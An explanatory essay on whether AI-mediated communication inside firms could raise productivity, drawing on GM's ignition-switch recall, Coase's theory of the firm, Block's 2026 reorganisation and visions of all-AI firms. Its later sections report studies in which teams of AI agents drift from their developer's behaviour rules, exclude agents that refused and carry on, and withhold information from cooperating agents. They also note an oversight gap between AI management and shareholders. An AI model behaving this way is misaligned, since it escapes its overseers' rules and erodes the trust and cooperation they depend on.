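# Whether AI-enabled instant communication inside organisations could meaningfully raise economic productivity

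## How information moves inside a firm and why it is costly

People in large firms spend a good part of the working day exchanging facts, requests and decisions with colleagues. Economists use the term "coordination cost" for the time, delay and error involved in making separate people's work fit together. AI systems built on large language models, programs that read and write ordinary language, can now record a meeting and, within seconds, summarise it, translate it and send the result to whoever needs it. Some economists and technologists expect this to make firms far more productive, while others expect little gain because they doubt that slow messages were ever the main difficulty.

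### One complaint and four jobs

A case from General Motors shows what communication inside a firm has to achieve. Almost as soon as the Chevrolet Cobalt was on the road, drivers complained that the ignition key slipped too easily from "run" to "accessory", stalling the car while it was moving. Those complaints had to reach engineers who could redesign the switch, and a safer car had to come back to drivers, a process that took about a decade. GM admitted that the switches caused more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

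GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why. His firm interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents. Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, told a US Senate subcommittee about failures at almost every step. These can be grouped by which of four jobs went wrong: capturing information, condensing it, routing it or interpreting it.

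Capturing means putting an event into a form that other people can use. GM captured the complaints well enough but failed to capture its own repair. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stronger one but kept the old part number. GM's records therefore showed no change, and for years investigators could not explain why accidents looked so different before and after the 2008 model year.

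*A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval* (Huber, 1986) draws on a chapter Huber wrote with Richard Daft to distinguish a summary, which shortens a message but keeps its meaning, from a "modification", which distorts the meaning. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* recounts that GM classed stalling in the Cobalt as a "customer convenience" issue. The label passed for a summary but was a modification, because it left out that a stalled Cobalt loses its power steering and power brakes.

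Routing means getting a piece of information to the people who need it without sending it to everyone else. At GM, one engineer knew that the Cobalt's ignition switch fell below the company's specification, but the people investigating the car did not learn this until 2013.

Interpreting means working out what the information implies. In 2004 and 2005 GM's engineers knew about the stalls but did not understand that a key in the accessory position also disabled the airbags. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the record of a June 2014 hearing, GM linked the airbag failures to the car's power mode in 2009 but needed four more years to link the power mode to the switch. Even then, it was an outside investigator, working for a dead driver's family, who made the discovery by taking two switches apart and comparing them.

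Scholars of organisations divide the work similarly. Huber (1991), in *Organizational Learning*, separates it into acquiring knowledge, distributing it, interpreting it and keeping it in memory.

AI tools now capture, condense and route much of the information inside firms. Meeting software transcribes discussions and lists decisions. Assistants inside mail and chat programs shorten long threads and draft replies. Other systems read documents, messages and task lists as they change to track where each project stands, which used to take weekly status reports. Search across company records has probably changed the most. *When Less Is More* (2026) describes a medical-device firm in China with about 9,000 workers, which in March 2025 gave all its non-production staff an assistant trained on its technical documents, customer records and regulatory archives. Before that, employees had to search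 several separate systems.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) estimate in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that such a tool can take in several hundred to a couple of thousand pages in one pass, and retrieval methods can look up relevant passages in far larger stores. That might have mattered a great deal at GM, whose own databases held information linking the airbag failures to the switch. People outside GM had made the connection by 2007, and a system with the wiring diagrams and crash files could plausibly have made it too. But a search tool would not have found the design change itself, which an engineer hid by keeping the old part number.

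### Speed, precision and agreement

A message can arrive quickly and still be wrong. Huber retells a case from the Vietnam War in which a US division ordered that hamlets must never be burned down. The brigade radioed its battalion to burn none unless it was absolutely convinced that the Viet Cong were inside. The battalion told the company to burn the hamlet if it thought any were there, and the company commander told his troops to burn it. Radio carried each message immediately, but the troops received the opposite of the original order. A technology can improve either speed (how soon a message arrives) or precision (how much of its meaning survives) without improving the other.

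People can receive the same information and still not agree on what to do. MPR News describes the "GM nod", the company's name for a meeting in which everyone heard a plan, agreed to it and then did nothing. Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, distinguish two problems that managers tend to confuse. Uncertainty is the lack of an answer to a clear question, such as why clerks are leaving, and a survey can resolve it. Equivocality arises when people interpret the same situation in conflicting ways and may not even know which question to ask. The paper's example is whether to buy another company. Data cannot settle that question, and more data may add to the confusion, so managers talk until they reach a shared view.

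People may also understand each other perfectly but want different things. Sinchaisri and Wang (2026), in *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams*, model two regional managers who adjust their plans while an AI assistant passes on their reports. Each privately wants a stronger or a weaker response than headquarters does. In the model, when the two plans must match closely, the firm does better if the assistant passes on only facts, because managers who also know each other's preferences shift their plans towards aims that headquarters does not share.

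The direction in which information moves also matters. Upward information includes the reports, problems and local facts that the front line sends towards the top. Much of it is local knowledge, meaning facts about particular circumstances that mainly the person on the spot knows. Friedrich Hayek thought no central planner could ever gather such knowledge. Downward information includes the goals, priorities and instructions that the top sends to the front line. Sideways information moves between people who don't manage each other. In the Cobalt case, information had to move in all three directions. The complaint had to go up, the switch engineer had to tell the crash investigators, and an order to recall the car had to come down.

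### Why firms exist and why they stop growing

Firms bear these costs because the alternative, coordinating through market prices, has costs too. Around 1930 Ronald Coase, then a student in London, was taught that prices coordinate production by themselves. If steel runs short, its price rises and buyers use less of it without being told to. Coase could not explain why, in that case, firms had managers, whose job is to coordinate. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) also recalled that Lenin had said Russia would run as one big factory, and that many Western economists called this impossible even though the West had some extremely large factories of its own.

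In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) argued that firms exist because using a market is costly. A buyer has to find out the prices, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange. Employment replaces these contracts with a single one, under which a worker agrees, for pay and within limits, to follow directions. This suits a buyer who cannot specify in advance what will be needed. For example, a carmaker does not know which part will fail next year, so it keeps engineers on the payroll.

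This raises the opposite question of why one giant firm does not produce everything. Coase's main reply was that as a firm grows, each additional transaction costs more to organise than the last, and the person in charge more often puts people and materials to the wrong use. Both problems get worse when the work covers more places or becomes more varied, and when prices are likely to change. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or organising it in another firm.

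Coase wrote that the telephone and the telegraph tend to enlarge firms because they make it cheaper to organise work at a distance. He added in a footnote that a telephone also makes it cheaper to deal with outsiders, and that firms will shrink if it cuts that cost by more. The same holds for AI. *The Headless Firm* (2026) forecasts larger firms in fields with stable knowledge, such as logistics and manufacturing, but not in every field. Whether firms grow or shrink, the economy spends less on coordination, so firm size is a poor measure of the gain.

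A recent model puts numbers on Coase's limit. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, let output per worker rise with size because larger firms divide work more finely, and fall with size because attention is scarce and details go missing when work changes hands. A score, here called c, measures how well people coordinate. As long as c is below 1, output per worker peaks at a best size:

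best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

At a coordination score of 0.75, the best firm size is six. Six programmers in one firm make 5.0 units each, and twelve in one firm make 4.8 each, so twelve do better as two firms. Greater skill raises output at every size but doesn't change the best size. Raising the coordination score to 0.875 increases the best size to thirteen and output per worker by about a third. A firm that stayed at six people would still get most of that gain. The values are invented for illustration, but the model shows that a firm can gain from better coordination without growing or reorganising.

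### Hubs, spans and layers

If 100 people all had to keep one another informed, they would need 4,950 links (100 × 99 / 2). If 99 of them reported to the hundredth, they would need only 99. For 200 people, the numbers are 19,900 and 199. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the same comparison for n local units, which need n(n − 1) links among themselves but only n to a headquarters. They count each direction separately and place the hub outside the group. A headquarters can also choose actions that fit together, which the units may fail to do on their own.

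The manager through whom information passes is the bottleneck. With 99 subordinates, a manager working a 40-hour week could give each one about 24 minutes and would have no time left for anything else. Firms therefore use layers of managers, as Roman legions and the early railroads did. The number of people one manager directly supervises is the span of control. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, treats it as the inverse of the coordination cost per link. If each subordinate takes up an eighth of a manager's time, the manager can supervise eight people, and if AI halves that time, the manager can supervise sixteen.

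The span then fixes the number of layers, a layer being one level of managers. The head of a firm with span S reaches S people directly, S × S people with one layer of managers in between, and so on, multiplying by S each time. A firm with N workers needs enough multiplications to reach N, which gives Farach's formula:

layers = log N / log S, rounded up

For a firm with 4,096 front-line workers, counting its head as the top layer, the formula works out as follows.

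| Span | Layers | Managers in each layer, from the bottom | All managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 512, 64, 8, 1 | 585 |
| 16 | 3 | 256, 16, 1 | 273 |
| 64 | 2 | 64, 1 | 65 |

A report that goes from the front line to the head of the firm changes hands four times at a span of 8 and twice at a span of 64. Because the number of layers falls with the logarithm of the span, each layer takes a larger increase in span to remove than the last. Doubling the span from 8 to 16 removes one layer, but removing the next means quadrupling it to 64. In real firms, spans differ from one department to the next.

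The table can also be used to estimate how much productivity a firm could gain just by employing fewer managers. Suppose the 4,096 workers produce the same output as before and everybody works the same hours. Moving from a span of 8 to 16 then raises output per hour by about 7%, and moving to 64 raises it by 12.5%. Removing every manager, if that were possible, would raise it by 14%. A much larger gain would have to come from savings in the workers' own hours, quicker and better decisions, or projects that were once too hard to coordinate.

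### What would count as a gain

Productivity here means output per hour worked. It rises when people produce the same output in fewer hours, or more or better output in the same hours. Faster messaging alone does not raise it. If an AI assistant saves an engineer an hour of reading and she spends that hour on more messages, her output per hour does not change.

A one-time rise in the level of productivity differs from a lasting rise in its growth rate. Suppose better communication lifts output per hour by 12.5% and firms take ten years to adopt it. Growth is then about 1.2 percentage points a year higher for those ten years before returning to its old rate, and the economy keeps the 12.5% gain. A lasting extra percentage point of growth a year would add less over the first ten years but about 35% after thirty, and the gain would keep growing. Better communication would have that effect only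 if it kept speeding up the discovery of new products and methods.

There are three broad views of how much AI-enabled communication could raise productivity. Those who expect a large gain think big organisations are slow mainly because they are hard to coordinate, and that AI can take over most of the work of passing information between people. The most extreme version is the all-AI firm, an imagined firm in which AI systems, often copies of one model, do all the work and management. The gain would be modest if messages and meetings take up only part of the week and a person must still make the important decisions. Those who expect a small gain point to failures like GM's, where the damage came from things that people did not write down, understand or act on.

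## The case for a large gain: AI as the carrier of information between people

In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha argued in March 2026 that companies have middle managers mainly because somebody has to carry information, and that AI can now carry it instead. Dorsey runs Block, the American payments company that owns Square and Cash App, and Botha, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, sits on Block's board. They made the argument weeks after Block announced that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs. Neither is a neutral observer, since Block has begun to sell AI tools for this purpose to other companies.

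Proponents of a large gain argue that a hierarchy exists to route information. One person can supervise only a few others, so a large firm needs many layers, and every layer slows information down. They say AI can keep a current picture of the whole business that anyone in the firm can consult, so the firm no longer needs a permanent layer of middle managers.

### From the Roman army to the organisation chart

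Dorsey and Botha begin their essay with the Roman army. Eight soldiers shared a tent under one leader, ten tents made a century under a centurion, six centuries made a cohort, and ten cohorts made a legion of about 5,000. Each commander gathered reports from below and passed down decisions from above. They say one leader can manage between three and eight people well, and they treat this as a limit that still applies to every large organisation.

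After Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, reformers created a General Staff of trained officers who planned operations, processed information and coordinated units instead of fighting. Dorsey and Botha describe this as middle management before the term existed. In the 1840s and 1850s, engineers from the US military academy at West Point brought military organisation to the railroads, where informal management was failing and train collisions were killing people. In the mid-1850s Daniel McCallum of the New York and Erie Railroad, which had thousands of workers spread over more than 500 miles, drew what Dorsey and Botha call the world's first organisational chart.

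Some technology companies have tried to do without a management hierarchy. The shoe retailer Zappos abolished management titles and lost many of its staff. The games company Valve found its flat structure hard to extend beyond a few hundred people, and Spotify moved back towards conventional management as it grew. Dorsey and Botha conclude that nothing until now could route information well enough to replace a hierarchy.

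The history supports them less than they suggest. Their own figures put ten tent leaders under each centurion and ten cohorts in each legion, so the Romans exceeded the supposed limit of eight at two of their four levels. The people in these stories also did more than pass messages. Gerhard von Scharnhorst, one of the Prussian reformers, wanted staff officers to supply talents that "incompetent Generals" lacked, which takes judgement. To prevent collisions, a railroad needs someone with the authority to hold a train, as well as a way of knowing where the trains are.

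### A model of the firm in place of the middle layer

Block's staff work remotely, so their decisions, designs, code and problems are written down or recorded. Dorsey and Botha want AI to read these records continuously and maintain a "company world model", a picture of what people are building, what is stuck and where resources are going. An engineer who wants to know why another team's project is late would ask the model instead of a manager. A "customer world model", built from transactions, would give a similar picture of each buyer and seller. They trust payments more than surveys because people lie on surveys, whereas a payment records something that happened.

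Both models would feed an "intelligence layer", software that assembles Block's basic services into offers for particular customers. In the essay's example, a restaurant's cash is tightening ahead of a seasonal dip. The software detects this, puts together a short-term loan, adjusts the repayment schedule and offers the loan before the owner has looked for one. No product manager decided to build that offer. When an offer requires a service that Block doesn't have, that service goes onto the list of things to build. The design would therefore remove much of the planning as well as the weekly status report.

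Three kinds of job would remain. Individual contributors build and run the systems. A "directly responsible individual" owns one problem, such as the loss of merchants in a particular segment, for perhaps 90 days, and can pull in people from several teams to solve it. Player-coaches still write code or design products, and also train the people around them.

In Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey*, an interview about the essay, Dorsey said that at most about five people stood between him and any employee. He wanted to cut that to two or three during 2026, and ideally to have all 6,000 staff report to him. AI would have to do far more to meet some of these targets than others. If every manager in a firm of 6,000 had the same number of direct reports, three managers between the head and the front line would mean eight or nine reports each, a number the Romans managed without AI. Two would mean about 18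 each. With none, Dorsey would have 24 seconds per employee in a 40-hour week, and nearly everything a manager does would have to be done some other way.

### Why the gain could exceed the hours saved

A firm in which each manager has eight direct reports could gain about 14% by removing every manager. Dorsey and Botha expect a larger gain, because they think information flow determines how fast a company does everything else.

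Suppose a decision needs four approvals in turn. Each takes a manager 30 minutes, and the request waits two working days before each manager gets to it. The approvals take two hours of labour in total, and the waiting adds eight working days. A tool that halves the managers' reading time saves one hour of labour, while one that removes the waiting saves no labour but brings the decision eight working days sooner.

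How much the firm loses from those eight days depends on what was waiting for the answer. If five engineers can do nothing useful until it comes, the firm loses 320 hours of work, 160 times the time it spent on the approvals. If they have other things to do, it loses little beyond the effort of switching tasks. Ten such decisions hold up a project for 80 working days, or about four months, if they must follow one another, but for only eight days if they can run side by side.

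Small savings in a manager's work can remove a surprising amount of waiting, because queues grow steeply when the person at the front of them has almost no slack. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and vary in length,

average wait = average time per request × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the manager's working time that requests take up. With 30-minute requests, a wait of two working days (16 hours) means that u is about 97%. If AI summaries cut each request to 27 minutes, u falls to about 87% and the average wait drops to about three hours. A 10% saving in work has removed about 80% of the delay. The benefit disappears, though, if staff notice that the manager has become quicker and send more requests.

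Dorsey and Botha would go further and drop most of the approvals, arguing that the person closest to the work would now know what the approvers knew. Cutting four approvals to one saves an hour and a half of labour and six days of delay per decision. But if one in every hundred decisions is a mistake that the three removed managers would have caught, and fixing it takes more than 150 hours, the firm loses more labour than it saves. It then gains overall only if the shorter delays are worth more than the extra labour.

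Better routing could also stop people from solving the same problem twice. Before the essay appeared, contributors to an online forum on AI safety had discussed a "coordination explosion", modelled on the "intelligence explosion" in which an AI rapidly becomes more capable. The idea was that language models could transform how people coordinate without inventing any new technology, because they were already good at extracting useful facts from messy records and delivering them to people. In the forum's example, a software company's AI records how each developer fixes a bug and advises the next person who meets a similar one. That might save the second developer a day, though counting messages or meetings would not have shown that this time could be saved. The writer who proposed this offered it only as a possibility. One commenter replied that people have worked very hard on coordination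 problems for a long time, and that these may be among the last problems anyone solves.

### Whether managers mainly carry information

Managers also judge proposals, settle conflicts, develop people and answer for results. If these tasks make up most of the job, faster routing of information doesn't make managers unnecessary. Dorsey and Botha accept that people must still do this work, and they try to divide it among their three roles.

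They also leave a lot of judgement to humans. The interviewer, Brian Halligan, who used to run the software company HubSpot, suggested that under Dorsey's plan AI would make most of the decisions. Dorsey and Botha both disagreed. Botha said that leaders choose the firm's aims and AI helps to communicate them. Dorsey said that AI gives people more context for their decisions. In the essay, people work "on the edge", where the company meets the outside world, and make the decisions that the model shouldn't make alone, especially in ethical matters, novel situations and moments when a mistake could destroy the firm. Dorsey and Botha think a firm can separate routing from the rest of a manager's work and do the rest with far fewer layers, but they don't propose abolishing management.

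They have a good reply on who answers for results. One named person owns each problem, which is better than the "GM nod". Their reply on developing people is partial. Player-coaches would do it, and Dorsey hopes coaching will eventually become an assignment instead of a reporting line. But somebody must still set pay and dismiss poor performers, and the essay doesn't assign that job to anyone.

Conflict is harder for them. Suppose one responsible individual wants to lend more to restaurants so that they stay with Square, while another wants to reduce losses on loans, and both want the same three engineers this month. A world model could show everyone the clash within seconds, but it couldn't resolve it unless someone had already decided which aim matters more. Under the essay's plan, both individuals have "full authority" to pull in staff from other teams, so someone senior to both has to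 choose. With fewer layers of management, more of these disputes would reach Dorsey, whose time is limited. Daft and Lengel thought more data could not settle this kind of disagreement.

About four years into building HubSpot, Halligan ran a small version of the experiment by abolishing organisation charts and titles. The staff hated it, and after about nine months he brought the charts back. Halligan now thinks the company lacked an intelligent system to gather its signals and help with decisions. He may be right, but the staff could just as well have missed knowing who could settle an argument or promote them. Zappos and Valve fit either explanation. Confirming Halligan's would require evidence that flat firms with a good AI system do better than flat firms without one.

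### Whether the record holds enough

Remote work gives an AI system more to read than office work does, because people write down what they would otherwise say in a corridor. Dorsey adds in the interview that a chief executive normally depends on being told things, and people hold back because of politics, emotion or kindness. A system that reads an engineer's original report bypasses four managers who might each have softened it. This argument is strong where somebody has recorded the fact honestly.

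It fails where the record is empty or wrong, as GM's entry for the redesigned ignition switch was. People who know that an AI system reads everything may also write more cautiously. In the forum discussion, the person who proposed the "coordination explosion" expected people to resist such systems because the systems seem to work better the more they invade privacy.

Dorsey and Botha reply that people on the edge will notice what the model can't detect, such as trust, cultural context or "the feeling in a room". But those observations still have to reach others in the company. Suppose a Square salesperson senses that restaurant owners have stopped trusting the company, which the lending team also needs to know. If the salesperson writes it down, the model depends on that person's effort and candour. If not, somebody has to notice and pass it on, which was part of the middle manager's job.

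Payment records have a similar gap, because they show what people did but not why. A restaurant that borrows may be expanding or failing. Dorsey said in the interview that getting the company and customer models to predict reliably was still "very much a research bet", though he thought the problem was solvable.

The authors expect some companies to gain more than others. They think the design suits firms that understand something difficult about their customers and keep learning more. For a firm without that understanding, they write, AI is "just a cost optimization story", which cuts staff and improves margins for a few quarters. Much of the work on a building site or in a care home also leaves no detailed record, so results from a payments company can't simply be scaled up to the whole economy.

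### Block since February 2026

Block announced on 26 February 2026 that it would cut more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus jobs. Its shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next day (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*). Dorsey said in the Sequoia interview that he had asked his senior team whether they would build the same company if they were starting with current AI tools, and they all said no. They then estimated the smallest staff the company needed to keep the service running, satisfy regulators and still grow. The process took less than three weeks. Block therefore cut the staff while the system meant to do their coordinating was still at an early stage, by the essay's own account.

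Business Insider interviewed seven Block employees, and none was clear how the change would work, according to Josh Bersin's *Is Block's Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether* (2026). Estrada's *She joined Block to build AI. Weeks later, AI cost her job* (2026) describes a worker who lost her job weeks after joining. Dorsey conceded that the company made mistakes in choosing whom to cut. By mid-March it had rehired about four people, one of whom said the company had blamed a "clerical error", according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). People Matters found no sign of a wider reversal.

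Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), which contains its first-quarter letter to shareholders, reports that code changes per engineer rose more than 2.5 times between January and mid-April. Incidents after a code change were down more than 70% from a year earlier. An internal AI system called Builderbot was making 15% of the changes, with people stepping in only for the final decision to release them.

These figures are weak evidence for Dorsey and Botha's argument. Code changes are not a unit of output, and the average per engineer would rise if Block had dismissed people who made few changes. More importantly, the gains come largely from AI that writes and checks code, which could help a company with any number of layers of management. Some of the improvement also came before the reorganisation, because Block announced the cuts almost two months into the first quarter.

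Buzz, a platform on which Block's staff and AI agents work together, comes closer to the essay's idea. Block released it publicly in July, and Dorsey said on the second-quarter earnings call that a very small team had built it (StatementDog, *Block, Inc. (XYZ) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*). When asked for proof that the reorganisation was on track, he pointed to how fast Block was releasing products. In November Block launched Builderlab, a version of its internal tools for other companies, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), which also reports that Block spent 11% less on product development in the third quarter than a year before. Headcount fell by much more, so Block's output per dollar has probably risen by less than its output per person.

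Gross profit (revenue minus direct costs) kept growing after the cuts. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) and Shaju and Srivastava's *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (2026) both credit Cash App for the third-quarter results. 24/7 Wall St. points to Cash App's lending in particular.

| 2026 | Growth in gross profit on a year earlier | Growth in consumer lending on a year earlier | Forecast of gross profit for the year |
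|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 27% | 82% | $12.33 billion |
| Second quarter | 25% | 59% | $12.51 billion |
| Third quarter | 22% | 40% | $12.63 billion |

Block beat its own forecasts, but its growth and the growth of its lending both slowed in each quarter after the reorganisation. Gross profit also overstates what Block earns from lending, because Block deducts bad loans only after calculating it. Losses on transactions, loans and customer debts rose 65.6% to $602 million in the third quarter, according to 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026). That is an increase of about $240 million, compared with about $580 million for gross profit.

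Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, described to Fortune (2026) a path from about $1 million of gross profit per employee in 2025 to about $2 million in 2026. Most of that increase would come from dividing gross profit by fewer employees. If a firm cuts 40% of its staff and gross profit stays the same, gross profit per employee rises by 67%. If gross profit also grows by 22%, the ratio slightly more than doubles. Producing more with fewer people is still a productivity gain if the remaining staff don't work much longer hours, but the ratio can't show whether AI made it possible.

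The obvious rival explanation is that Block had hired too many people and could dismiss some of them without any help from AI. Ahuja denied that the cuts were about bloat, but Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) noted that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its shares lagged. Weeks before the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10% of the staff were already at risk in a broader overhaul.

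After the February cuts, Block began eliminating more roles on 4 November, in customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, an entertainment site's summary of reporting by Business Insider. The number is not public. The internal notice mentioned better tools for routine tasks but not AI specifically. Dorsey's February memo, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dorsey's Block to Cut Over 4,000 Jobs, Citing AI Driven Shift*, had defended a single large cut by arguing that repeated ones are "destructive to morale, to focus" and to trust.

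Block has kept growing for eight months with about 40% fewer people, which shows that a large payments company can operate, at least for a while, with far fewer staff than Block had in January. But Block changed its staffing, coding tools and structure while its lending was growing fast, and no comparable company changed only how information moves. Some costs of thin management may also take years to appear, as they did with GM's ignition switch. Even if firms that adopt AI generally have fewer layers of management, that alone wouldn't make them more productive. The most direct test of Dorsey and Botha's claim would be to measure, before and after the layers are removed, how long decisions take from request to answer and how often the firm later has to reverse them. Block has mostly pointed to code changes, product launches and profit instead.

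## The case for a very large gain: firms staffed by copies of one AI

Dorsey and Botha would keep thousands of people at Block and use AI to carry information between them. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) goes further and describes how a firm staffed entirely by AI might work. He assumes future systems that can do basically anything a person can, and he is only 25% sure that firms of such systems will work roughly as he describes.

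An all-AI firm has no human working hours, so its productivity has to mean output per dollar spent on computing, energy and everything else it buys, rather than output per hour worked.

### Copying, merging and a central mind

Patel first argues that a firm that has trained one AI engineer as good as Google's best could run another for the price of the computing. The copy would have the original's skills, judgement and tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to put into words. A firm could also copy a whole team that works well together and assign a thousand copies of it to different projects.

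He expects management to change even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees. In the essay, copies of an "AI Sundar" replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, review every code change and answer every customer. Because the copies all have the same goals, nobody has to check whether a subordinate is pursuing different ones.

A central model, "mega-Sundar", would learn from everything the copies see. It could read their summaries or take in their internal representations (the patterns of numbers inside a neural network as it works), or engineers could edit its network directly. The copies would also exchange internal representations with one another, and Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

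His case combines two gains, one from cheap expertise and one from better communication. A thousand copies of an excellent tax adviser, each with its own clients, would be very valuable even if they never exchanged a message. Better communication adds something only when the copies' work has to fit together, as it does when they design a car.

Patel also sets limits on the idea. Following the essayist Gwern Branwen, he says that a firm that plans everything internally can drift away from what customers will pay for, so it still needs profits and losses as an outside test. A second limit is the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone hired to act for others has different aims or knows things they can't check. Patel thinks this problem would vanish inside the firm but get worse between the AI management, which knows everything, and the shareholders, who know "roughly nothing". The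 central model would also be expensive, and he suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for it.

### Shared aims and different information

Wei Dai, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made the argument about shared aims six years earlier, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Large firms can spread fixed costs over more output, but coordination costs limit how far human firms can grow, as Coase had argued. Dai argued that AI workers who all shared the chief executive's aims would remove almost all the coordination costs that come from differences in values. These include the cost of monitoring staff and the deals that fall through because each side hides what it knows, as when a buyer won't tell a seller the most they would pay. Dai wrote that copies of one AI could ask each other for this information and get an honest answer.

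The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that aims are only part of the problem. In Shah's experience of large companies, the difficulty was that the company's plan was too big and complex to understand easily, not that people disagreed with it. Perfectly loyal workers would have the same difficulty, and explaining the whole plan to everyone might not be worth it.

GM's ignition switch case shows the difference between sharing aims and sharing knowledge. An engineer who shared all of GM's aims would presumably have recorded the redesigned switch under a new part number. But the engineers who didn't connect the stalls with the airbags were missing a fact, and they would still have been missing it if they had agreed with their colleagues about everything.

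Dai answered that a merged firm could run its divisions almost as separate companies, with a chief executive looking for the rare cases where coordinating them is worthwhile. The divisions would then have little to tell one another. Shah worried that they would also have no outside competitors to compare themselves with, which is close to Patel's point about markets. Shah eventually came to think that conflicting aims harm firms significantly more than the other problems do. Dai still had some doubt, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that people with perfectly matching values could still coordinate badly.

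Neither of them had data, and experiments since then suggest that the premise needs revising, because copies of one model don't automatically behave as if they had the same aims. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same business problems to single AI agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. One team worked as a consultancy, with managers, specialists and interns who emailed each other, and another wrote software. Across 12 tasks, mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals but followed Anthropic's published rules of behaviour less closely. When planning how a social media company could grow, the single agent scored 6.53 out of 7 for following the rules and the team scored 3.41.

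The agents had the same training but different jobs. Each worked on its own narrow piece and lost sight of rules that applied to the whole. When some consultants refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. An owner who looked only at the business scores would see a gain, so this also illustrates Patel's problem with shareholders.

The honest answers Dai describes aren't guaranteed either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, researchers told groups of agents to maximise the group's revenue in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped, which suggests that training could fix the behaviour. These models are old now, but the result is a reason to test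 whether agents share aims instead of assuming they do.

### What it costs for everyone to read everything

Even if the copies share their aims and always tell the truth, they still have to read what the others tell them. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If 1,000 agents each write a 1,000-token report and read all the others, each agent reads 999,000 tokens and together they read 999 million. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, that costs about $1,000. A firm could easily afford this once a day, but doing it every minute, day and night, would cost about $1.4 million a day.

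A hub is far cheaper. It reads the million tokens once and writes a 5,000-token digest, which all 1,000 agents read. The total falls to 6 million tokens, or $6. But the digest is only 0.5% as long as the reports combined, an average of five tokens per report.

The hub has to choose which five, and if it doesn't know about the crashes, a note that a supplier has changed a part but kept its number will look trivial. The hub could write a separate digest for each agent, but it would need to understand what each one is working on. The agents could instead put their reports in a shared store and search it when they need something. That cuts the reading even more, but an agent will only search if it suspects there is something to find.

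Copies do have an advantage here because they start with the same training and background. A digest can leave out everything they already know, so five tokens will convey more between copies than between strangers. They lose some of this advantage as each one gathers experience the others lack.

Patel asks what Google could do with a million AI software engineers. Communication would be much more expensive at that scale. If each engineer wrote 1,000 tokens and read what all the others wrote, together they would read about a quadrillion tokens, at a cost of $1 billion a round. Even a single hub would struggle, because it would have to read a billion tokens of reports. If one model can take in a million tokens at a time, the firm would need 1,000 hubs that each cover 1,000 engineers, five more to read those hubs' digests, and one at the top.

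That is a hierarchy with three layers. Human managers who each supervised eight people would need seven layers for the same workforce, so the firm of copies would be much flatter. Each layer would still lose information, though. The model at the top would read 25,000 tokens out of the original billion, or 0.0025%. Cheaper computing would allow longer digests, but the cost of everyone reading everything rises with the square of the number of agents, so if a firm grew tenfold, computing prices would have to fall a hundredfold to keep the bill the same.

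### How well teams of AI agents work together

Software companies already run teams of AI agents, and researchers have started to measure how well the agents coordinate. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of such teams, using seven systems. They read 150 of the records closely and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: bad system design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the result. Faster messages would mostly help with the second group. A list of failures can't show whether a single agent would have done better, because that requires giving the same task to a single agent and a team.

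*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison on six sets of tasks, using nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and pooled their answers. In the second, they debated as equals. In the third, they worked under a lead agent, and the fourth combined debate with a lead agent. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget.

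| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Routine office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

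The changes are relative, so the best kind of team raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was close to zero.

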